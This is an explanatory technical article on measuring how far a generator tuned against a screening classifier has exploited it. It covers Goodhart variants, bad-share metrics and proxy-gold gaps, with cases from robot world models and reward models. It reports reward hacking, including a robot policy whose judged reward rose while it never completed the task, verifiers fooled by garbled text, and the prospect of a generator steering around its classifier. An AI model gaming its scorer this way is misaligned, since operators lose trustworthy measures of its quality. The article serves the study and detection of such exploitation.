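# Measuring how far a filtered generator has exploited its classifier

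## Generators, screening classifiers and how one comes to exploit the other

Machine-learning models increasingly train on data that other models produced. One model, the *generator*, produces many candidate samples. A second model, the *screening classifier*, scores them, and only samples that score high enough go into the training set. The score is a proxy for a sample's quality, which takes a lot of work to check directly.

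Filtering by classifier score works as long as high-scoring samples are also good. This can break down when the operator selects or tunes the generator for high scores, because scores can rise in two ways. The samples can get better, or they can drift toward the kinds of bad sample that the classifier wrongly accepts. Researchers call the second outcome exploitation of the classifier, or reward hacking. "Exploitation" doesn't imply intent here, since even a generator with nothing resembling a goal will drift this way if its tuning rewards it.

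### From world model to trained agent

The running example is a *world model* that produces practice episodes for a robot. As *DreamTest* (2026) describes it, a world model learns how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions. From a starting state, it predicts the observations and rewards that follow and when the episode ends, so an agent can practise without using the real environment. Many world models produce video, while others work in text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict the next state of environments in seven domains, including phones, browsers and desktops. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes how these predicted futures serve as synthetic experience for training a robot's policy, the learned rule that picks its actions.

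NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a control model for humanoid robots, shows the whole pipeline in use. Its developers fine-tuned video generators on 88 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot by remote control. They then gave the generators starting frames with new written instructions and generated 827 hours of video. A commercial multimodal language model checked eight frames from each clip and removed clips that did not follow the instruction. Another model inferred the robot's actions from the video, and the developers trained the robot model on the video and inferred actions along with its other data.

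With only eight frames, the judge cannot detect a cup that slides through the edge of a table between two of them. It was also meant to check the instruction, not the physics. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) uses a stricter screen. It converts generated videos into actions, replays the actions in a physics simulator, and drops whatever is physically inconsistent before the policy trains.

Generated training material needs screening because much of it can be unusable. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in web environments written by a language model were feasible, and three rounds of verification and repair raised that to 90.7%. Screening can also help the trained agent. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared training on all of a teacher model's attempts at command-line tasks with training only on attempts that passed a verifier. On the harder set, the screened data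 gave a score of 55.4 against 53.2, from 3,500 records instead of 7,100. The gap is about as large as the spread reported with each score, so the result is modest, but half the data did at least as well as all of it.

### Counting good and bad episodes

The *pass rate* is the share of generated samples that the screening classifier accepts. If the world model produces 1,000 episodes and the classifier accepts 300, the pass rate is 30%.

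The *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad samples that the classifier accepts. If an object passes through a wall in 200 episodes and the classifier accepts 30 of them, the rate for that defect is 15%. The rate depends as much on which bad episodes the generator produces as on the classifier, so it will rise if the generator shifts from obvious errors to subtle ones, even if the classifier doesn't change.

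Working out the rate requires a *gold standard*, a judgement of which episodes are bad that is treated as true for the purpose of the measurement. For a robot episode, it could come from a person watching the whole clip or a simulator replaying the actions. Whether the simulator is a gold standard depends on how it is used. If it is used to decide which episodes to keep, as in *Grounded-Dreamer*, it is the screening classifier, and the operator needs something else to check it against.

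A *blind spot* is a kind of bad sample that the classifier reliably accepts, such as a high-scoring episode in which an object passes through a wall. *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example from a generated clip, in which water pours into a cup but the level never rises, and the rim of the cup passes through a bottle. People spot this at once, but two strong vision-language models (models that take in images or video and answer in text) called the motion realistic. Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to an assumption that footage is real. Telling a model that the clips were generated made it catch more of the impossible ones, but also reject more of the good ones.

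Classifiers are also more accurate on some kinds of content than on others. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) asked four vision-language models to pass or fail videos of simple mechanics, such as two blocks sliding down matched ramps. The best model gave the correct verdict about 66% of the time overall, but 84% of the time on friction and 46.5% on rolling cylinders, which is no better than chance. These agreement rates don't separate wrongful acceptances from wrongful rejections, so they are not false acceptance rates, but they do show how much room a generator would have for exploiting such a classifier.

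The *KL divergence* measures how far the distribution of selected or tuned outputs has moved from that of the *baseline generator*, which is the generator before anyone tuned it to pass the classifier. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its old one, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If the operator keeps exactly half of the world model's episodes, each surviving episode is twice as likely as before, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7 nats.

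### Three ways of applying pressure

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly the operator has selected or tuned for the classifier's score. The mildest kind leaves the generator unchanged and affects only which of its episodes reach the agent. The operator either raises the threshold or draws n episodes from the same starting state and keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n. A threshold that only 5% of episodes clear moves the accepted set log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the baseline. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.8 nats at n = 16, about 6 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, so the number of episodes needed rises steeply with distance from the baseline.

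Selection can still exploit the classifier's blind spots if the baseline generator occasionally produces episodes that fall in them. Suppose one episode in 1,000 shows an object passing through a wall in a way that earns a top score. Such an episode appears among the candidates 0.4% of the time with n = 4 and 63% of the time with n = 1,000, and when it appears, it is selected.

The second method fine-tunes the generator on its own accepted samples and repeats the process. *Agent2World* (2025) describes one round of this for a language model that writes world models as code. A set of testing programs runs each candidate, and the pipeline fine-tunes the model only on the work histories whose final version passes. This method changes the generator itself, so small advantages compound. Suppose 1% of episodes fall in the classifier's blind spot, the classifier accepts all of those and 40% of everything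 else, and each round of fine-tuning reproduces the accepted mix exactly. The odds of a blind-spot episode then grow two and a half times per round. After five rounds, these episodes make up half of the output, and the pass rate has climbed from 41% to 70%. Real fine-tuning is less exact, but the output shifts in the same direction, and the operator sees the pass rate rise throughout.

The third method uses the classifier's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The generator produces an episode, the classifier scores it, and training adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring output more likely, over thousands of small steps. Each step starts from the result of the last, so the generator can reach outputs that the baseline would almost never produce. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, whereas under reinforcement learning the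 KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also warn against using KL to compare optimization pressure across methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same change in score.

*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes the videos that robot world models produced when trained this way against existing scorers. Blur, shadows or foreground objects hid physical defects. Motion shrank to almost nothing, since a still scene contains few mistakes. Backgrounds lost detail. Some videos superficially matched the prompt but broke physical laws.

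*CoRe* (2026) reports measurements for a closely related method, in which a video generator trains directly on a loss computed from a frozen scorer. Over 1,000 steps, the score rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. This run included an extra training term that held the generator near its original data. Without that term, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such failures to the generator updating while the scorer stays fixed, which leaves any quirk in the scorer in place until the generator's updates reach it.

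### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, stated the general principle that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the idea into four mechanisms. In its formal set-up, there is a true goal G, a measurable proxy M and a threshold c, and a regulator permits every state whose M is at least c. This closely matches screening, with the classifier as the regulator's test and episodes as the states.

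*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the score equals true quality plus random error. The top-scoring episodes are then partly good and partly lucky, so their true quality falls short of their score. Gao and colleagues calculate the shortfall for normally distributed quality and error. When the two vary equally, an episode that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average. Under these assumptions, a stricter threshold always helps somewhat. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows, however, that if large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality), score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. A classifier that is nearly always about right but occasionally gives a smeared, meaningless episode an enormous score will fill the top of its ranking with such episodes. In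 *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) found that stricter filtering of web text first helped and then hurt the models trained on it. He suspected regressional Goodhart, though normally distributed error alone could not have caused the harm.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes samples outside the range in which the score and the goal were related. For example, a classifier may have learned that smoother motion means a more realistic episode, which was true of every baseline episode it saw. But if selection pushes smoothness far enough, nothing in the scene moves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply. Gao and colleagues consider it the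 main reason that, past a certain point in their experiments, more optimization lowered true quality.

In the *causal* variant, the operator intervenes on something that was correlated with quality but did not cause it. Suppose episodes with crisp shadows tended to have correct physics because both came from scenes that the world model had learned well, and the classifier responds to shadows. Selecting episodes with crisp shadows from a fixed generator still favors correct physics, because the correlation holds. But tuning the generator to draw crisper shadows leaves the physics unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore tie this variant to intervention and the previous two to selection, and an operator who moves from thresholds to tuning takes on a new kind of risk.

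*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. One example is a contractor, paid per accepted episode, who works out that the classifier never checks behind furniture and stages every collision there. A generator that could model its classifier and steer around it would be another. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were powerful enough to do this, and cautioned that their results might not hold for models that are.

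*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional kind is not what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection is historically fair, but the regressional kind still has to stay on the list for screening. It occurs with every imperfect classifier, and an operator who forgets it will mistake ordinary bad luck for exploitation.

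### What the operator can see

An operator with only the classifier to go on sees scores and pass rates. Take a baseline generator whose episodes are half good, and a classifier that accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. After some tuning, the pass rate goes from 50% to 70%. Here are two ways to get there, with made-up numbers:

| | Good episodes generated | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Pass rate | Bad episodes among those accepted |
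|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Tuned, samples improved | 75% | 90% | 10% | 70% | 4% |
| Tuned, blind spot found | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 36% |

The operator can see only the pass-rate column. Exploitation is a rise in the last column over the baseline's 10%, which the classifier cannot measure. Studying individual scores does not help much, since an episode in a blind spot is by definition one that scores well. It can be a warning sign when generated videos score as more realistic than real ones, as they did at step 500 of the *CoRe* run, where generated videos averaged 0.753 and real ones 0.554. But that comparison already uses real footage, and a tuned generator could score below real footage and still be exploiting the classifier.

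In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a simulated robot had assembled a nut, and its verdicts served as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the simulator's own record of success showed that the robot never completed the task. The optimized model was the robot's policy rather than a generator of episodes, but in either case the operator can't tell from a rising score alone whether the model has improved.

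Outside information can also indicate that a generator has not exploited its classifier. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) used a vision-language judge to train models that write animation code, then had people check the judge's verdicts. Agreement was 88.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 88.7% after reinforcement learning, which the paper presents as confirmation that the gains were genuine. This is decent evidence, because exploitation during reinforcement learning should have lowered agreement. However, the agreement rate can also hold steady if wrongful acceptances replace wrongful rejections.

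Such a check also goes out of date. *WorldPhy* (2026) fine-tuned an automatic scorer on more than 12,000 human ratings of generated robot videos and found that it matched human judgement better than the alternatives did. The plan is to use the scorer to guide the training of world models. Its agreement with human ratings was measured before that training, so the operator will have to measure it again on the tuned models' output.

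## What to count as exploitation

Even an untuned generator will get some bad episodes past an imperfect classifier, so a bad episode in the training set is not by itself evidence of exploitation. The operator needs to know whether tuning has made bad episodes more common among the accepted ones. The *bad share* is the fraction of accepted episodes that are bad by the gold standard. Exploitation is the increase in the bad share from the baseline generator to the tuned one, measured with the same classifier at the same threshold.

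### A worked example

In this invented example, a baseline world model produces 1,000 episodes, 600 good and 400 bad. The classifier accepts 95% of the good ones (570) and 10% of the bad ones (40). The pass rate is 61% (610 of 1,000), and the bad share of accepted episodes is 6.6% (40 of 610).

The operator then tunes the generator, and the pass rate climbs to 90%. Let b be the fraction of generated episodes that are bad and f the false acceptance rate. If the classifier still accepts 95% of good episodes, then

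0.95 × (1 − b) + f × b = 0.90.

There are two unknowns and only one equation, so many stories fit the same pass rate.

In the first explanation, the generator has improved and the classifier catches bad episodes as well as before. Then f is still 0.10, the equation becomes 0.95 − 0.85b = 0.90, and b is 5.9%. Out of 1,000 episodes, about 59 are bad, and the classifier accepts about 6 of them. It accepts 900 episodes in total, so about 0.65% of the accepted episodes are bad.

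In the second story, the generator still makes 400 bad episodes in 1,000, but they are now a kind the classifier tends to miss. Of the 900 accepted episodes, 570 are good, so the other 330 are bad. The false acceptance rate is 330 in 400, or 82.5%, and the bad share of accepted episodes is 330 in 900, or 36.7%.

A 90% pass rate is compatible with any share of bad episodes from zero to 100%. A generator could pass 90% of the time with 5.3% bad episodes, all of them rejected, or with only bad episodes, 90% of them accepted.

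The pass rate differs in a third case, where the operator fine-tunes the generator on its own accepted episodes until it imitates them perfectly. Its output is then 93.4% good and 6.6% bad, the same mix as the accepted set. The classifier accepts all of it because it accepted the same kinds of episode before. The pass rate and the false acceptance rate are both 100%, but the bad share of accepted episodes is still 6.6%.

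| | Bad episodes generated | False acceptance rate | Pass rate | Bad share | Change in bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 10% | 61% | 6.6% | |
| Generator improved | 5.9% | 10% | 90% | 0.65% | −5.9 points |
| Blind spot found | 40% | 82.5% | 90% | 36.7% | +30.1 points |
| Accepted set imitated | 6.6% | 100% | 100% | 6.6% | 0 |

### Why the false acceptance rate can mislead

In the third story, the false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 100%, but the agent trains on the same material as before. The rate rises because the generator has stopped making the bad episodes that the classifier used to catch, so the only bad episodes left are those the classifier never caught.

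The odds that an accepted episode is bad equal the odds that a generated episode is bad, multiplied by the ratio of the false acceptance rate to the acceptance rate for good episodes. When the generator imitates the accepted set, the odds that a generated episode is bad fall 9.5-fold and the ratio rises 9.5-fold, so the odds that an accepted episode is bad don't change. When the generator finds the classifier's blind spot, the ratio rises more than eightfold while the odds that a generated episode is bad stay the same, so the odds that an accepted episode is bad also rise more than eightfold. The ratio alone is therefore misleading, because it rises more in the harmless case than in the harmful one.

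The false acceptance rate can rise steeply without any tuning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers (programs or models that decide whether an answer is correct), cites a verifier whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger, which means its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%. But a stronger generator also makes fewer mistakes, so the share of accepted answers that are bad can still fall. If bad answers fell from 50% to 5% of the output, and the verifier accepted 95% of good answers throughout, that share would fall from 25% to 4%.

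The change in bad share is the better headline number because it describes the material that the agent will train on. But it is a net figure, so improvement in the generator can offset a rise in the false acceptance rate. Suppose the tuned generator makes 10% bad episodes instead of 40%, and the false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 60%. The bad share is again 6.6%. By the definition, there is no exploitation, and the training set is no worse than before. But if the false acceptance rate had stayed at 10%, the bad share would have been 1.2%. An operator who wants to catch a blind spot while the generator is still improving overall should therefore also record what kinds of bad episode get through, and watch for any kind that is growing.

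### Other definitions in use

Published measures of exploitation differ from this one in their denominator or their baseline, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests verifiers for flaws before anyone trains against them. It defines an exploit rate as the share of all sampled outputs that are wrong but rewarded by the verifier. This equals the bad share among accepted outputs multiplied by the pass rate. In the worked example, the exploit rate is 4% for the baseline, 33% for the generator that found the blind spot and 6.6% for the one that imitates the accepted set. The imitator's rate is higher than the baseline's, although the accepted material is the same, because more of its outputs pass. The exploit rate is therefore a reasonable measure of how often reinforcement learning rewards a wrong output, but it is less suited to judging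 a filtered training set.

A second variant counts only recent gains. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to answer medical and science questions while a verifier model marked each answer against a list of criteria. They took the criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier, and calculated the weighted share that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak verifier, this exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong verifier, it stayed within 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

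The rises of 26 and 12 points fit the above definition of exploitation better than the levels do, because even the strong verifier wrongly credits something at every checkpoint. A rate restricted to new credits should reveal problems earlier than the bad share does. But that rate can be high while nearly everything credited so far is sound, so an operator can't use it to tell how much of the accepted material is bad.

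The third variant replaces the untuned baseline with a control trained on the gold standard itself. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained language models against deliberately weakened verifiers, while an exact verifier scored every output. The paper measured damage as the true reward lost relative to a model trained on the exact verifier. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides the true gain from tuning on the proxy by the true gain from tuning on the gold standard. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy did as well as the gold standard, and a negative ratio means that tuning on the proxy lowered the true reward.

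With a control of this kind, lost improvement counts as damage, which the change in bad share leaves out. The 10%-bad generator above, whose bad share remains at 6.6%, would probably compare poorly with one tuned on correct verdicts. But an operator who can tune on the gold standard has little need for a screening classifier, so this baseline is mostly useful in research.

### Which labels each quantity needs

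Measuring the pass rate requires no labels. To measure the bad share, the operator has the gold standard judge a random sample of accepted episodes. Measuring exploitation requires two such samples, one from the tuned generator and one from the baseline, screened at the same threshold and judged in the same way. The starting states must also match, because harder scenes can raise the bad share without any tuning. A few dozen labels per generator are enough to distinguish a bad share of 36.7% from one of 6.6%, but detecting a rise of one or two percentage points would take far more.

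The denominator of the false acceptance rate counts all bad episodes, including those the classifier rejected. So the operator must also label a sample of rejected episodes, which many pipelines throw away. With labels for both accepted and rejected episodes, plus the pass rate, the operator can calculate every quantity in the table above.

| Quantity | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Pass rate | None |
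| Bad share | A random sample of accepted episodes |
| Share of all output that is bad but accepted | The same sample, plus the pass rate |
| False acceptance rate; bad episodes generated | Random samples of accepted and of rejected episodes, plus the pass rate |

Labels on only the accepted episodes still limit what the false acceptance rate can be. In the second story, 33% of all episodes are bad and accepted, and 10% are rejected. The false acceptance rate is 33 in 43, or 77%, if every rejected episode is bad, and 100% if none is. For the baseline, where 39% of episodes are rejected, the same calculation gives a nearly useless range of 9% to 100%.

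If the classifier starts rejecting more good episodes, the share of accepted episodes that are bad goes up even when the number of bad ones accepted does not. Only labels on rejected episodes can show whether that has happened, which is another reason to save some of them.

### Selection without tuning

When the operator only selects, by raising the threshold or keeping the best of n, the generator is its own baseline. The share of bad episodes that the classifier's scores predict at the stricter threshold is a better comparison than the share at the old threshold, because a stricter threshold should lower the share anyway. Suppose the share was 6.6% at the old threshold, the scores predict 2% at the stricter one, and the share measured against the gold standard is 5%. The share has fallen, but it is two and a half times what the scores predicted.

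For selection, exploitation is therefore the shortfall of true quality below what the classifier's *calibrated* score predicts, 3 percentage points in this case. To calibrate the scores, the operator labels a random sample of baseline episodes, groups them by score, and records what fraction of each group is good. That fraction becomes the calibrated score. Its average over the selected episodes is the predicted share of good ones, which the operator then compares with the labels. (Researchers who design molecules use a related baseline, in which they compare groups of molecules with matching scores.)

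Calibration corrects for regressional Goodhart, in which selected episodes score high partly because of noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed, it multiplies a score's distance from the average by a fixed factor, which Wen and colleagues give as the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. If that factor is a half, an episode that scores four points above average should be two points better than average. If its gold-standard score is two points above average, the classifier is noisy but has not been exploited. If it is only half a point above, noise does not explain the shortfall of a point and a half.

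If the calibration were perfect for every episode that selection might reach, there would be no shortfall. In practice, it commonly fails in two ways. First, labels are scarce at the top of the score range. A blind-spot episode that turns up once in 1,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from a calibration sample of 500, but best-of-1,000 will usually find one. Second, operators usually pool all starting states when they calibrate, while best-of-n compares only episodes from the same starting state. Suppose episodes in tidy scenes score high and are mostly good, but within any one scene the score does not predict quality. The pooled calibration will look excellent, but picking the top-scoring episode in each scene will not improve quality.

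### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is no substitute

Most operators already have a measure that takes less work, the classifier's accuracy on a labelled test set, but in the worked example it cannot detect exploitation. On a test set drawn from the baseline generator, the classifier correctly labels 95% of the good episodes and 90% of the bad ones, or 93% overall. This accuracy is still 93% after tuning in all three stories, because neither the classifier nor the test set has changed. On the tuned generator's output, accuracy would be 95% in the first story, 64% in the second and 93% in the third.

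*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) provides evidence of this gap from a synthetic task. A trained verifier was much less accurate on the output of a model tuned against it than its performance on the untuned model's output suggested.

A test score might still help the operator choose, in advance, a classifier that will resist exploitation. Wen and colleagues tested this for *reward models*, which score a language model's answers and correspond to the screening classifier here. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different fraction of the labels flipped for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard and the others as proxies. For every pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the *regret*, meaning how much worse a language model was when optimized for the proxy instead of the gold standard.

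More accurate proxies tended to give better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. But proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. Drawing the test answers from the model about to be optimized did not reliably help, which would be expected if the problem lies in the answers the model gives after tuning.

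Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual correctness, hardly correlated with regret (0.17 under best-of-n and 0.06 under PPO). Calibrated scores can still serve as a baseline for selection, but a small average error on a test set doesn't ensure that the few top scores picked by selection are well calibrated.

The gold standards in this experiment were also reward models, and the proxies' flaws came from randomly flipped labels. Real blind spots are systematic, so accuracy may well predict less outside the laboratory. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tuned four language models against each of 13 reward models that differed more naturally, and used another reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between accuracy and true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

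Shang and colleagues explain part of this by showing that some errors matter more than others. A wrong score has little effect on tuning if the model almost never gives that answer, or if the score stays below the model's current average. Some errors even help. If a mediocre answer is much more common than an excellent one, tuning can get stuck on the mediocre one, and a proxy that wrongly gives it a low score prevents that. Accuracy on a test set counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues also adjusted the accuracy measure to excuse errors that were probably harmless, which usually improved the correlation, but not beyond 0.4.

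*RewardBench 2* (2025) is more favourable to test sets. It found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models did at best-of-n selection, but that results in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. Together with the results of Wen and colleagues, this suggests that a test score is a decent guide to choosing a classifier for selecting outputs, but a weaker guide to choosing one to tune a generator against. In both cases, the score does not measure how far a particular generator has exploited the classifier since the test.

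The closest case to a screening classifier is in *From Accuracy to Robustness* by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), where verifiers accept or reject answers to mathematics problems. They took a small language model that already worked as a verifier and fine-tuned it to verify better. On fixed test sets, its average precision (one minus the bad share) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used each version to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and used the combined verdict as the reward for reinforcement learning.

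Training with the original verifier raised the model's mathematics score to 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone. The fine-tuned verifier did better on both test measures, but the model hacked it. The verifier's rewards drifted away from the verdicts of GPT-4o, the gold standard, and the model's best score was 55.6. Huang and colleagues probed verifiers of this type directly and found that they could be fooled by empty characters or garbled text, which few answers contain in a test set of sincere attempts at mathematics problems.

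### Correcting a known bias

An operator who finds a blind spot will usually correct the classifier and test it again. If the second test uses the same fixed data, it has the same weakness as the first. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for reward models' tendency to favour long answers. One published correction fits a curve of score against length, over all answers to all prompts, and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the bias appeared almost gone after this correction, with the average absolute correlation between score and length across five reward models falling from 0.316 to 0.037.

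The test pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each set. On three of the four state-of-the-art reward models, length mattered more after the correction than before, and all three corrected models favoured short answers. One of them had already favoured short answers, but the other two had favoured long ones, and the correlation for one of those two went from +0.088 to −0.228. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, length mattered more on all four models after the correction, and the corrected models favoured long answers. The length bias had therefore come back among the answers that best-of-n chooses between, and its direction depended on the prompts.

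The correction mostly had little effect on answer quality. On AlpacaEval, the corrected selections were slightly worse than the uncorrected ones for two of the five reward models and slightly better for two. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model and by less than a point, if at all, with the others. A different correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations, did better. On AlpacaEval, it weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models and improved the selected answers for four. So it is possible to correct a bias, but a near-zero pooled correlation is not evidence that a correction has worked.

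Tuning can also move the problem to another feature, which is the "substitution" in the title of the paper by Lamparth and colleagues. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The runs without a penalty showed no such decline. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used one language model and one reward model, with four runs per setting, and the interval around the 41% is wide (29% to 52%).

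The paper also proves that no score computed on the fixed test data can rule this out, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, so every test score is identical. Only the starting generator differs. After tuning, the correction succeeds cleanly in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and only lowers quality in the fourth.

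The cases differ because the effect of removing a reward depends on how features correlate in the starting generator's own output. For example, removing the reward for length raises quality if the generator's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. Test data from another source cannot show which is true.

When the test data come from the baseline generator, an operator who knows how strongly the tuning will follow the classifier's score can reweight the labelled baseline samples to estimate what the tuned generator will produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when tuning concentrates on outputs that the baseline rarely makes, because the sample contains few or none of them. This happens when tuning leads the generator to exploit a rare blind spot in the classifier, so the operator then has to label new samples from the tuned generator.

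## Comparing the classifier's score with a gold standard

Measuring how exploitation grows with optimization pressure takes far more labels than people can usually supply. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth, which let them measure true quality at every level of pressure. Later studies have copied this design.

### A large model in place of human judges

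The generators in the experiment were language models that answer written instructions. The gold standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and the proxies, which correspond to the screening classifier, had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy in this set-up. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper that reuses the set-up to test ensembles, explains that the difference in size imitates the fact that real human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

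The procedure had five steps.

1. The baseline generator wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which a tenth served as a test set.
2. Gao and colleagues trained each proxy on the remaining comparisons, so a proxy knew the gold model only through its verdicts.
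3. They optimized a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. At each level of pressure, they recorded the average score that the proxy gave to the chosen answers and the average score that the gold model gave to the same answers.
5. They put the scores on comparable scales, with the baseline generator's average at zero, and plotted both against the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance.

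The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

This pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters was used to pick the best answer from sets of different sizes. From 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, the highest of the three. An operator looking only at this prompt would conclude that choosing from more answers had helped.

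### The shape of the two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the average gain in gold score over the baseline. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

R = d(a − b d),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. a describes how quickly the gold score rises at the start of optimization, and b describes how strongly the gains then shrink and reverse. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the baseline's level at d = a/b. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of tuning.

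Here is how the best-of-n formula works out with the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.3, for a proxy whose own score rises by exactly d:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain by the proxy's score | Gain by the gold standard | Proxy-gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.77 |
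| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 3.00 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 43 adds almost nothing to true quality, and increasing it from 43 to 60,000 erases most of the improvement from selection. The proxy's score does not show either effect.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new data, since a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the new gold scores well. They tested the reinforcement-learning formula less strictly, by refitting it to the early part of each run and comparing it with the rest. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, and therefore none for the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so an operator has to measure that gap.

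The *proxy-gold gap* is the difference between the quality predicted by the proxy's score and the quality measured by the gold standard. Gao and colleagues treat it as a sign of how far the generator has exploited the proxy, and the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) does the same. The gap is a good measure of how much accuracy the proxy has lost, but it doesn't show that quality has fallen. At n = 16 in the table, the gap is already 0.55 while the gold score is close to its peak. An operator who stopped as soon as a gap appeared would lose most of the benefit of selection.

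The gap also includes some ordinary noise, so for pure selection it equals exploitation only after calibration. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies to match the gold model's confidence, but they still interpret the difference between the proxy's initial slope and the constant a as regressional Goodhart.

How much a generator exploited its proxy depended mainly on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The generator's size made little difference. The 6-billion-parameter generator started from better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap. This is reassuring for an operator who wants to switch to a larger generator, although Gao and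 colleagues compared only two sizes.

The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of what an operator gains by retraining the classifier on fresh labels along the way. Suppose tuning covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage and the same a and b throughout. Adding up the stages gives

R = d(a − b log d + b log k),

so retraining adds b d log k to the final gold score. It leaves the part that depends on a unchanged, because a fresh proxy is as noisy as the old one. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, and it must break down when the stages become very short.

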